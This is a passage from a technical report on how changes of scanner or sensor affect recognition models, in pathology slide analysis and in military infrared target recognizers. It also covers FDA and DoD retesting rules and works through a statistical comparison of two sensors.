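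A year earlier, another Lunit team had isolated the scanner's effect by scanning each of 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*). They used five encoders to predict whether each tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of a model's six outputs by the size of their average, then averaged this ratio over all specimens. A ratio of 0.4 means the spread between scanners is 40% of the typical output.

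To reduce the effect of scanner differences, ScanGen adds a small network after the encoder. Training pulls together the embeddings of one specimen from different scanners and pushes apart those of different specimens from the same scanner. The researchers trained it on 54 specimens and tested it on 224 others.

| Encoder | Variation between scanners, without ScanGen | With ScanGen | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen |
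|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

Variation fell for every encoder, by between 8% and 69%. The AUC also rose for every encoder, perhaps partly because ScanGen was trained on specimens from the same collection as the test set, while the models without it were trained only on public slides. The measure of variation divides by the average output, and an output of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. The ratio therefore becomes very large for borderline specimens, and a few of them could dominate the result. The measure also doesn't show how many patients would get a different answer.

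Training with three types of scanner improved agreement by 27%, but using more than five brought no further improvement. The worst combinations most often included two similar Leica models, so a developer with a limited budget should choose scanners that differ from one another.

### Shifted scores with stable ranking

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examines effects closer to what a hospital would notice. The team scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital on each of five devices: two Grundium models, a Philips, and two units of the same Hamamatsu model. They tested 14 encoders on five tasks, such as grading the tumour and predicting whether it would respond to hormones. The small models learned each task from an American collection of slides, so none had trained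 on the Stockholm images.

AUC was similar across the scanners for most encoders and tasks, but for most pairs of scanners, predicted probabilities were systematically higher on one scanner's images than on the other's, even for the same slides. The same combination of similar AUC and shifted probabilities tripled recalls in Grampian, but the evidence here is less confounded because the patients and slides were identical.

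Thiringer and colleagues also measured how well the final answers agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4, for the encoder Phikon-v2 predicting the protein HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 predicting oestrogen receptors.

With a kappa of 0.4, a model's results can differ between scanners on many of the slides that matter most for treatment. HER2 status helps decide which drugs a patient receives, and about 8.8% of the Stockholm tumours were HER2-positive. If a model called that share positive on each of two scanners, with a kappa of 0.4, its results would differ on only about 10% of all slides, but about 55% of the slides called positive on one scanner would be called negative on the other.

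The two Hamamatsu units gave nearly identical results with almost every encoder, though Virchow separated them slightly. Replacing a scanner with another of the same model therefore looks much safer than switching to a different scanner model. Other pairs of scanners differed widely. When the researchers took a slide image from one Grundium scanner and looked for the most similar embedding among the Philips images, CONCHv1.5 found the same slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%.

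Larger and newer encoders were not more robust. The two most robust encoders had learned from images with captions, but they were not among the most accurate. A ResNet trained on everyday photos was poor at telling tissue apart. It gave similar embeddings to different slides as well as to scans of the same slide from different scanners, and the latter made it seem robust by one measure.

Some scanners may also lose information. For tumour grading, most encoders did worst on the Grundium scanner with the lowest magnification. Similarly, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), all the models for outlining tumours did worst on the same scanner, even though every model had trained on its images, so a mismatch with the training data is unlikely to explain the result.

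### Correcting the shift

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) suggests that each scanner shifts all embeddings by roughly the same amount in the same direction, because the embeddings from each scanner form a cluster of similar shape in a different place. If the shift were exactly uniform, subtracting it would correct for the scanner.

Hou and Huang compared embeddings of the same tissue from a reference scanner and four others in the SCORPION dataset. Subtracting each scanner's average shift reduced the distance between embeddings by 39% for one encoder and 21% for another. Much of the difference between scanners therefore varies from one piece of tissue to the next, and a single offset per scanner can't remove it.

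Hou and Huang's method estimates the shift from nine other regions of the same slide, so it requires neither a second scan nor the scanner's identity. On a scanner left out of training, it reduced the distance between embeddings by 26% and 16%. Most of this reduction came from a correction that would suit any slide, and only 6 to 9% came from information about the particular slide. Hou and Huang caution that closer embeddings do not prove that diagnoses stay correct.

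*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that goes further by retraining the encoder itself, and applies it to seven encoders. The training images show 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners, with 16,278 matching locations in each of the 91 combinations of staining and scanner.

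During training, the encoder receives a small image from one version and has to find the same location among 900 images from another. All 900 have the same scanner and stain, so the encoder can't succeed by recognising the camera, the shortcut that caused errors in models trained on web photos. SPECTRA trains only added weights, equal to 3 to 4% of the encoder's size, and needs no diagnoses.

The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of training and used them to test how often an encoder picked the right location from 256 candidates.

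| Change between the two images | Before SPECTRA (%) | After SPECTRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 75.2–97.8 | 99.1–99.7 |
| Stain | 56.0–83.0 | 88.3–93.1 |

The test used new scanners and stains but reused the same tissue, so it probably overstates how well SPECTRA would do on new patients. On a separate collection of cancer slides, average AUC over 38 tasks rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038.

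But on one set of tumour images, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The encoders may have stopped relying on clues about the hospital or lost useful information about the tissue, but the experiments don't show which.

The calibration results matter most for anyone using a fixed threshold. Calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of each diagnosis, got worse for four of the seven encoders. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites the Swedish study as part of its motivation but does not compare probabilities for the same slide across scanners in its calibration test. A hospital that adopted a retrained encoder would still have to check its thresholds on each scanner.

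### Adding a scanner to an approved product

In the United States, a company may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before its approved medical software can accept images from another scanner. Manufacturers must generally make a new submission when a change affects the product's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Adding support for another maker's scanner would meet this standard if the software's error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6% on that scanner's images.

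A company that agrees on a predetermined change control plan with FDA can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA reviews the plan along with the product. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

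The device consultancy StarFish Medical says a change plan may cover additional imaging systems. Laboratory tests offer a precedent. In a draft on change plans for all medical devices, FDA (2024) refers to a 2022 policy on how manufacturers may add certain instruments to a test it has already cleared.

The two-part retinal system would suit such a plan well. Its maker could name the new scanner, promise to retrain only the first network, and state in advance how many labelled scans it would use and the highest error rate it would accept. The 2018 test might not be enough evidence, though, because all its scans came from Moorfields clinics. Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, test data should generally come from multiple sites that did not supply the training data.

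If a retrained model fails to meet the performance criteria agreed in the plan, FDA treats the failure as a possible deviation from the plan. Selling a product that deviates from its plan would generally be illegal, so the company would have to keep the old version or make a new submission. The guidance also recommends telling users about each change and the product's current performance.

These plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes to its own product. In Grampian, the recognition model stayed the same while another company upgraded the X-ray machines. A plan could specify how to retest the model after such an upgrade, but the model's maker would first have to learn about the upgrade.

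## Replacing the infrared sensor on a military platform

Armies began pairing recognition software with infrared sensors decades before neural networks were good at finding objects. Military engineers call the software an automatic target recognizer and the sensor a FLIR, for forward-looking infrared. The US Army had tested more than 75 recognizers, and had changed its sensors partly to suit them, by the time Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reviewed the results in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition*.

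### Early sensors and unstable images

Developers first assumed that the sensors were good enough and that the risk lay in the software and its processor. By 1987 that view had reversed. In *ATR System*, an Air Force paper, Lapp (1987) held that the infrared sensors then in service could not support a fully functional recognizer, and that existing algorithms might succeed with the right input.

In *Army's FLIR/ATR Evolution Path*, Chow and Jones (1989) reported that early recognizers produced different results from one frame to the next and raised many false alarms. They traced much of the inconsistency to unstable images. The software found a target by tracing its outline, which wobbled in these images.

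One cause was undersampling. The sensor's samples were too far apart to locate an edge precisely. Suppose a vehicle is 3.4 sample spacings wide. It covers three or four samples, depending on where its edge falls, so its measured width can jump by a third from one frame to the next. With samples four times as close together, it covers 13 or 14, a change of about 8%. Recognizers of the 1980s relied on measurements such as the ratio of a target's height to its length, so a jump of a third could easily make one vehicle look like another.

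Chow and Jones therefore examined the benefits of taking more samples per dwell, the time a point in the scene takes to sweep across one detector element. They also examined spacing the samples equally across and down the image, so that a target's measured shape does not depend on its orientation. Ratches and colleagues list the requirements the Army later set for second-generation sensors. The table matches these requirements with the faults they address.

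| Fault in first-generation images | Effect on a target | Second-generation requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Its edges shift between frames | Square pixels and closer samples in both directions |
| AC coupling (circuits that pass changes in a signal but lose its steady level) | A hot object can leave a dark streak beside it | Baseline restoration, which puts the steady level back |
| Interlacing (odd and even lines recorded in turn) | A moving target gets comb-like edges | All lines recorded in one pass |
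| Random noise | A faint target sinks into the background | Time delay and integration, which adds the signals of several detector elements that view the same point in turn |

Adding four signals in this way quadruples the signal but only doubles the random noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio doubles. Chow and Jones also blamed slow electronic drift, jitter in the scanning mechanism, platform movement and shimmer in the air, the last of which no sensor design removes.

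### Finer images and false alarms

Ratches and colleagues report how a cleaner signal affected recognition in tests at the Army's night-vision laboratory. The laboratory built a model landscape at 1:400 scale, with vehicles, rocks and trees painted by hand to imitate their thermal appearance. It filmed the model with a television camera and inverted black and white to make the picture look thermal, then ran eight recognizers on the images. For most of them, the share of targets found rose steeply until the signal-to-noise ratio reached between 4 and 7, then levelled off. A new sensor that raises the ratio from 3 to 6 should therefore help a recognizer of this kind far more than one that raises it from 10 to 20.

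Resolution had a less predictable effect. One recognizer compared parts of the image with stored templates of ten targets. It generally found fewer targets as the pixels became coarser, but against a highly cluttered background it also did worse at the finest resolution. Ratches and colleagues attribute this to confusion about where targets ended and background objects began, and about what the extra detail inside a target meant. The result is early evidence that more pixels can lower a fixed recognizer's score, though a neural network retrained on the finer images might well do better.

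False alarms were the larger problem. In fairly easy scenes, recognizers found 69% of targets on average and people found 68%, but the recognizers raised 8.2 false alarms per square degree of view, compared with 0.23 for people. At one kilometre, a square degree covers a patch about 17 metres on each side.

The laboratory's records also show that recognizers improved from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, but they can't show how much the new sensors contributed. The testers controlled the scenes to compare algorithms. An operator who is replacing a sensor needs a test that changes only the sensor and keeps the same software.

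By 2011, opinion about the sensor had changed again. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) judged that imaging sensors were close to the limits set by physics and that better recognition would have to come from better algorithms. False alarms were still frequent enough in ground combat for crews to switch the recognizer off, and they were dangerous because a crew that fires at a false target reveals its position.

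This is compatible with the papers from the 1980s, because Lapp and Chow and Jones were writing about sensors with serious faults, many of which the second generation was designed to remove. A sensor change can still do harm. Ratches's view concerns how much a better sensor can add, while much of the harm in the earlier cases came from images that were merely different. Ratches also made an exception for sensors that record a new kind of information, such as distance or several spectral bands.

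### The third-generation sight

The US Army's third-generation FLIR (3GEN) adds a second band, so it records both mid-wave infrared (roughly 3 to 5 microns) and long-wave infrared (roughly 8 to 12 microns). Defense Daily reported that an early Army market survey called for a 1,280-by-720-pixel detector that covers both bands, behind an adjustable aperture. Intelligence Community News' *US Army awards Raytheon, DRS $56 million* also lists four fields of view and better stabilisation.

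The same vehicle can look different in mid-wave and long-wave infrared images. If a surface at 32 °C and its background at 27 °C are both treated as ideal radiators, the surface gives off about 22% more radiation than the background at 4 microns (mid-wave), but only about 8% more at 10 microns (long-wave). Mid-wave images can also contain more reflected sunlight, so the difference between the bands changes between day and night.

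The aperture changes the image too. The f-numbers anticipated in the market survey ranged from 2 to 5, and a lens at f/2 passes about six times as much radiation as one at f/5. Diffraction also spreads each point into a spot about 2.44 times the wavelength times the f-number in width. At 4 microns and f/2, the spot is about 20 microns wide, or less than two of the planned 12-micron pixels. At 10 microns and f/5, it is about 122 microns, or ten pixels. The designers have probably avoided the worst combinations, but sharpness could still vary a good deal within one sight.

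The new sight may act like several different cameras for a recognition model. Its four fields of view and two bands could produce eight kinds of image, and a model that scores well on one kind may not score well on the others. *A FLIR for Innovation* (Nabors and Burkholder, 2018) describes software that automatically enhances the sight's images in real time. In the Lynred experiments, denoising meant to make images look better to people badly harmed pedestrian detection, so a developer should ask whether the model can receive the images before enhancement.

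Fielding has been slow. Nabors and Burkholder called the programme "recently completed" in January 2018, but the Army did not approve low-rate production until July 2023, as Roaten (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes. The Abrams tank was to receive the sight first. In April 2026, the government added $150 million to a contract for the assemblies that keep the detector cold, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Commits $150M to 3GEN FLIR Thermal Imaging*. That order is still for low-rate production and runs until January 2029. It supports the XM30, the planned replacement for the Bradley fighting vehicle, and a new version of the Abrams.

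Meanwhile, Shephard Media's *Leonardo DRS to support SGF-FLIR programme* reports that a contract for second-generation kits for the Abrams, Bradley and Stryker was due to run until early 2026. Raytheon alone had delivered more than 20,000 second-generation sensors in about a decade. The two generations will probably be in use together for years, so any recognition software the Army shares across its vehicles will have to work with both.

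### What is public about the software

None of these accounts reports how the same recognition software scored on both an older and a newer sight. The U.S. Army's *Supporting maneuver through acquisition* predicts that AI will be able to process the new sight's high-definition images. Nabors and Burkholder report longer detection ranges and fewer false alarms than with earlier sensors, but they give no figures and do not separate the crew's performance from the software's.

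Secrecy explains much of the gap. Ratches wrote that nobody could give precise data on current performance in an unclassified forum. Images of military targets and the specifications of the sensors that record them are typically classified. University researchers had therefore developed algorithms using civilian vehicles on American highways, and Ratches thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to extrapolate from this work to combat.

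The government has released one large collection for this purpose, with more than 300 gigabytes of mid-wave infrared and visible images of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people. As Ratches describes it, the collection has no long-wave images, so it can't be used to test how a model performs when moved between the two infrared bands. The two-camera drone recordings from Hamburg can't be used for this either, because both cameras were long-wave.

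An outsider therefore can't tell whether the Army's software did better or worse after past upgrades. The Army may know, but a supplier without access to classified results should not assume that an upgrade that helped gunners also helped the software.

### Whether a new sensor requires a new test

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons, in which software may find, track or identify targets but a person chooses which ones to engage. A tank whose software points out possible targets to the gunner counts as semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even one with the same sensor and model.

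Once a weapon has passed its initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must undergo "appropriate" verification, validation, testing and evaluation, and a new sensor is such a change. Separately, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved, but a change of sensor is not listed as a reason for fresh approval.

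| Platform that receives a new sensor | Retesting under the directive | New senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | No |
| Tank whose software suggests targets to the gunner | Yes, as appropriate | No |
| Autonomous weapon that already has senior approval | Yes, as appropriate | Only if something on the list changes substantially |

Under the list, retraining the model for a new sensor may count as changing the algorithm, but fitting the sensor and keeping the old model does not. Retraining could therefore require more paperwork, even though it is the safer choice. Officials could avoid this by approving a retraining procedure along with the original weapon, much as the FDA does with change plans for medical software.

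The word "appropriate" is also vague, since the directive sets no number of trials and no pass mark. The stated aim of the retest is to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, so a system that misses more enemy vehicles than before but never selects a wrong target might arguably pass. The directive does require tailored testing of each new "operating state" if the Pentagon's director of operational testing orders it. An additional infrared band or field of view might count as a new operating state.

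Other provisions apply more directly to a sensor change. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. A model with a separate first stage, like the retinal system that needed only its first network retrained, might be easier to reprogram. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring its data inputs for changes. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer is responsible for detailed guidance on how to test AI in weapons.

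These provisions may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. Anyone planning a sensor change should check which text is in force.

### Simulating a sensor before it is fitted

A developer can estimate the effect of a new sensor from its specifications before the hardware arrives. Tools for this include pyBSM, a sensor model written in Python, and NV-IPM, a model from the US Army's night-vision laboratory. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes both and uses its own sensor model to transform a large set of overhead images before giving them to neural networks.

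The calculation starts with sharp images and blurs them as the new sensor would. Each part of a camera weakens fine detail by some factor, and the factors multiply:

contrast kept by the camera = contrast kept by the lens × by the pixels × by the steadiness of the mount

Suppose the lens keeps 60% of the contrast in stripes of a given width, the pixels keep 70% and vibration leaves 90%. The camera then keeps 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 38%. The software blurs the images, resamples them at the new pixel spacing, converts brightness into electrons, adds shot noise and read noise, rounds to the new bit depth and applies the new camera's tone mapping. The developer then runs the old model on the result.

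Images used to simulate a new sensor must be sharper and less noisy than the ones that sensor would produce, because software can remove detail but can't supply what the original camera missed. An upgrade is therefore harder to simulate than a downgrade. Filming from closer can approximate an upgrade in resolution. At one kilometre, the old sensor puts as many pixels on a vehicle as a sensor with twice the resolution does at two kilometres, but the closer picture will have less haze and the background will be at the wrong scale. Filming from closer doesn't help simulate a new band, because a long-wave image doesn't record how brightly the same surfaces shine in the mid-wave.

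Designers have often judged a simulated sensor by how well a person could interpret its images, which may not predict how well a model will perform. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) simulated changes in resolution, sharpness and noise for three ship-detection models. The models generally performed worse when each pixel covered 200 centimetres than when it covered 100. Otherwise, the effects differed between models, and a worse image didn't always lower the score. The study did not measure how much scores vary by chance, so some of these exceptions may not be real, but they are reason enough to test the model that will be used.

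The Army has tested recognizers on both artificial and real images, with mixed results. Ratches and colleagues report that recognizers performed statistically the same on the model landscape as on equivalent thermal images. According to Ratches, recognizers found about as many targets in computer-generated scenes as in real images, but their false-alarm rates were very different. This was probably because the computer-generated backgrounds contained different target-like shapes and the simulated noise differed from a real sensor's.

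A trial on computer-generated images might therefore give a fair estimate of how many targets a model will find at a given threshold, but a poor estimate of how often it will raise a false alarm. Recalibrating the threshold should wait for real images from the new sensor. Transforming real images, as the 2019 study did, at least keeps the real backgrounds, which ought to make false alarms more realistic if the simulated noise is right.

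Even a few hundred real images from a prototype would let a developer check the simulation. If the model finds the same share of targets and gives the same number of false alarms on real and simulated versions of the same scenes, the developer can trust simulations of unfilmed weather or terrain more. If only the number of false alarms differs, the simulated noise and processing are the first things to check.

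### Testing both sensors on the same targets

The most convincing test is to mount both sensors on one platform, point them the same way and record the same targets at the same time. Suppose a team records 400 target presentations, each one vehicle on one pass, and runs the same model on both recordings, with these invented results.

| | New sensor: found | New sensor: missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
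| Old sensor: found | 310 | 30 | 340 |
| Old sensor: missed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 322 | 78 | 400 |

The model finds 85% of the targets with the old sensor and 80.5% with the new one. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the team can ignore the 358 presentations on which the sensors agree, because these favour neither. That leaves 42. If the sensors were equally good for this model, each of the 42 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the split would be close to 21 and 21. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

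χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the sensors were equally good, a value this large would occur only about 6 times in 1,000, so the team can be fairly confident that the model does worse with the new sensor. The loss is plausibly between about 1.4 and 7.6 percentage points.

Now suppose the team had tested the old sensor on 400 targets one month and the new sensor on 400 different targets the next, with the same totals of 340 and 322. It would have to compare the two percentages directly:

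z = (0.85 − 0.805) / √(0.8275 × 0.1725 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 1.7

The share of targets found across the two trials combined is 0.8275, and the share missed is 0.1725. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is inconclusive by the usual 5% standard. The plausible range now runs from a loss of nearly 10 points to a small gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4.5-point difference, the team would need about 1,100 targets for each sensor in separate trials, or about 400 in all with paired recording and this much disagreement between the sensors.

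The calculation is valid only if the presentations are independent. If the 400 presentations were 40 passes of ten frames each, the 30 targets lost with the new sensor might come from only three passes, and the evidence would be very weak. The team should spread its passes over different vehicles, distances, backgrounds and times of day, and include cold starts and every band and field of view that crews will use.

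The team should also count false alarms over the same stretch of recording and save all the model's scores, including those below the operating threshold. It can then choose a threshold for each sensor so that both produce the same number of false alarms, and repeat the McNemar test. If the 18-target gap disappears, the new sensor mainly shifted the scores. The team will also need to check the chosen thresholds on other recordings.

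If the gap remains, the team can retrain the model on separate recordings from the new sensor and run it on the same 400 presentations. Suppose the retrained model finds 356 targets at the same false-alarm rate, compared with 340 for the original model on the old sensor and 322 on the new one. The mismatch had then caused the original model to miss 34 targets, and the new sensor allows 16 more detections than the old one. If the retrained model finds only 325, the team should try other processing and more training data, and then consider keeping the old sensor.
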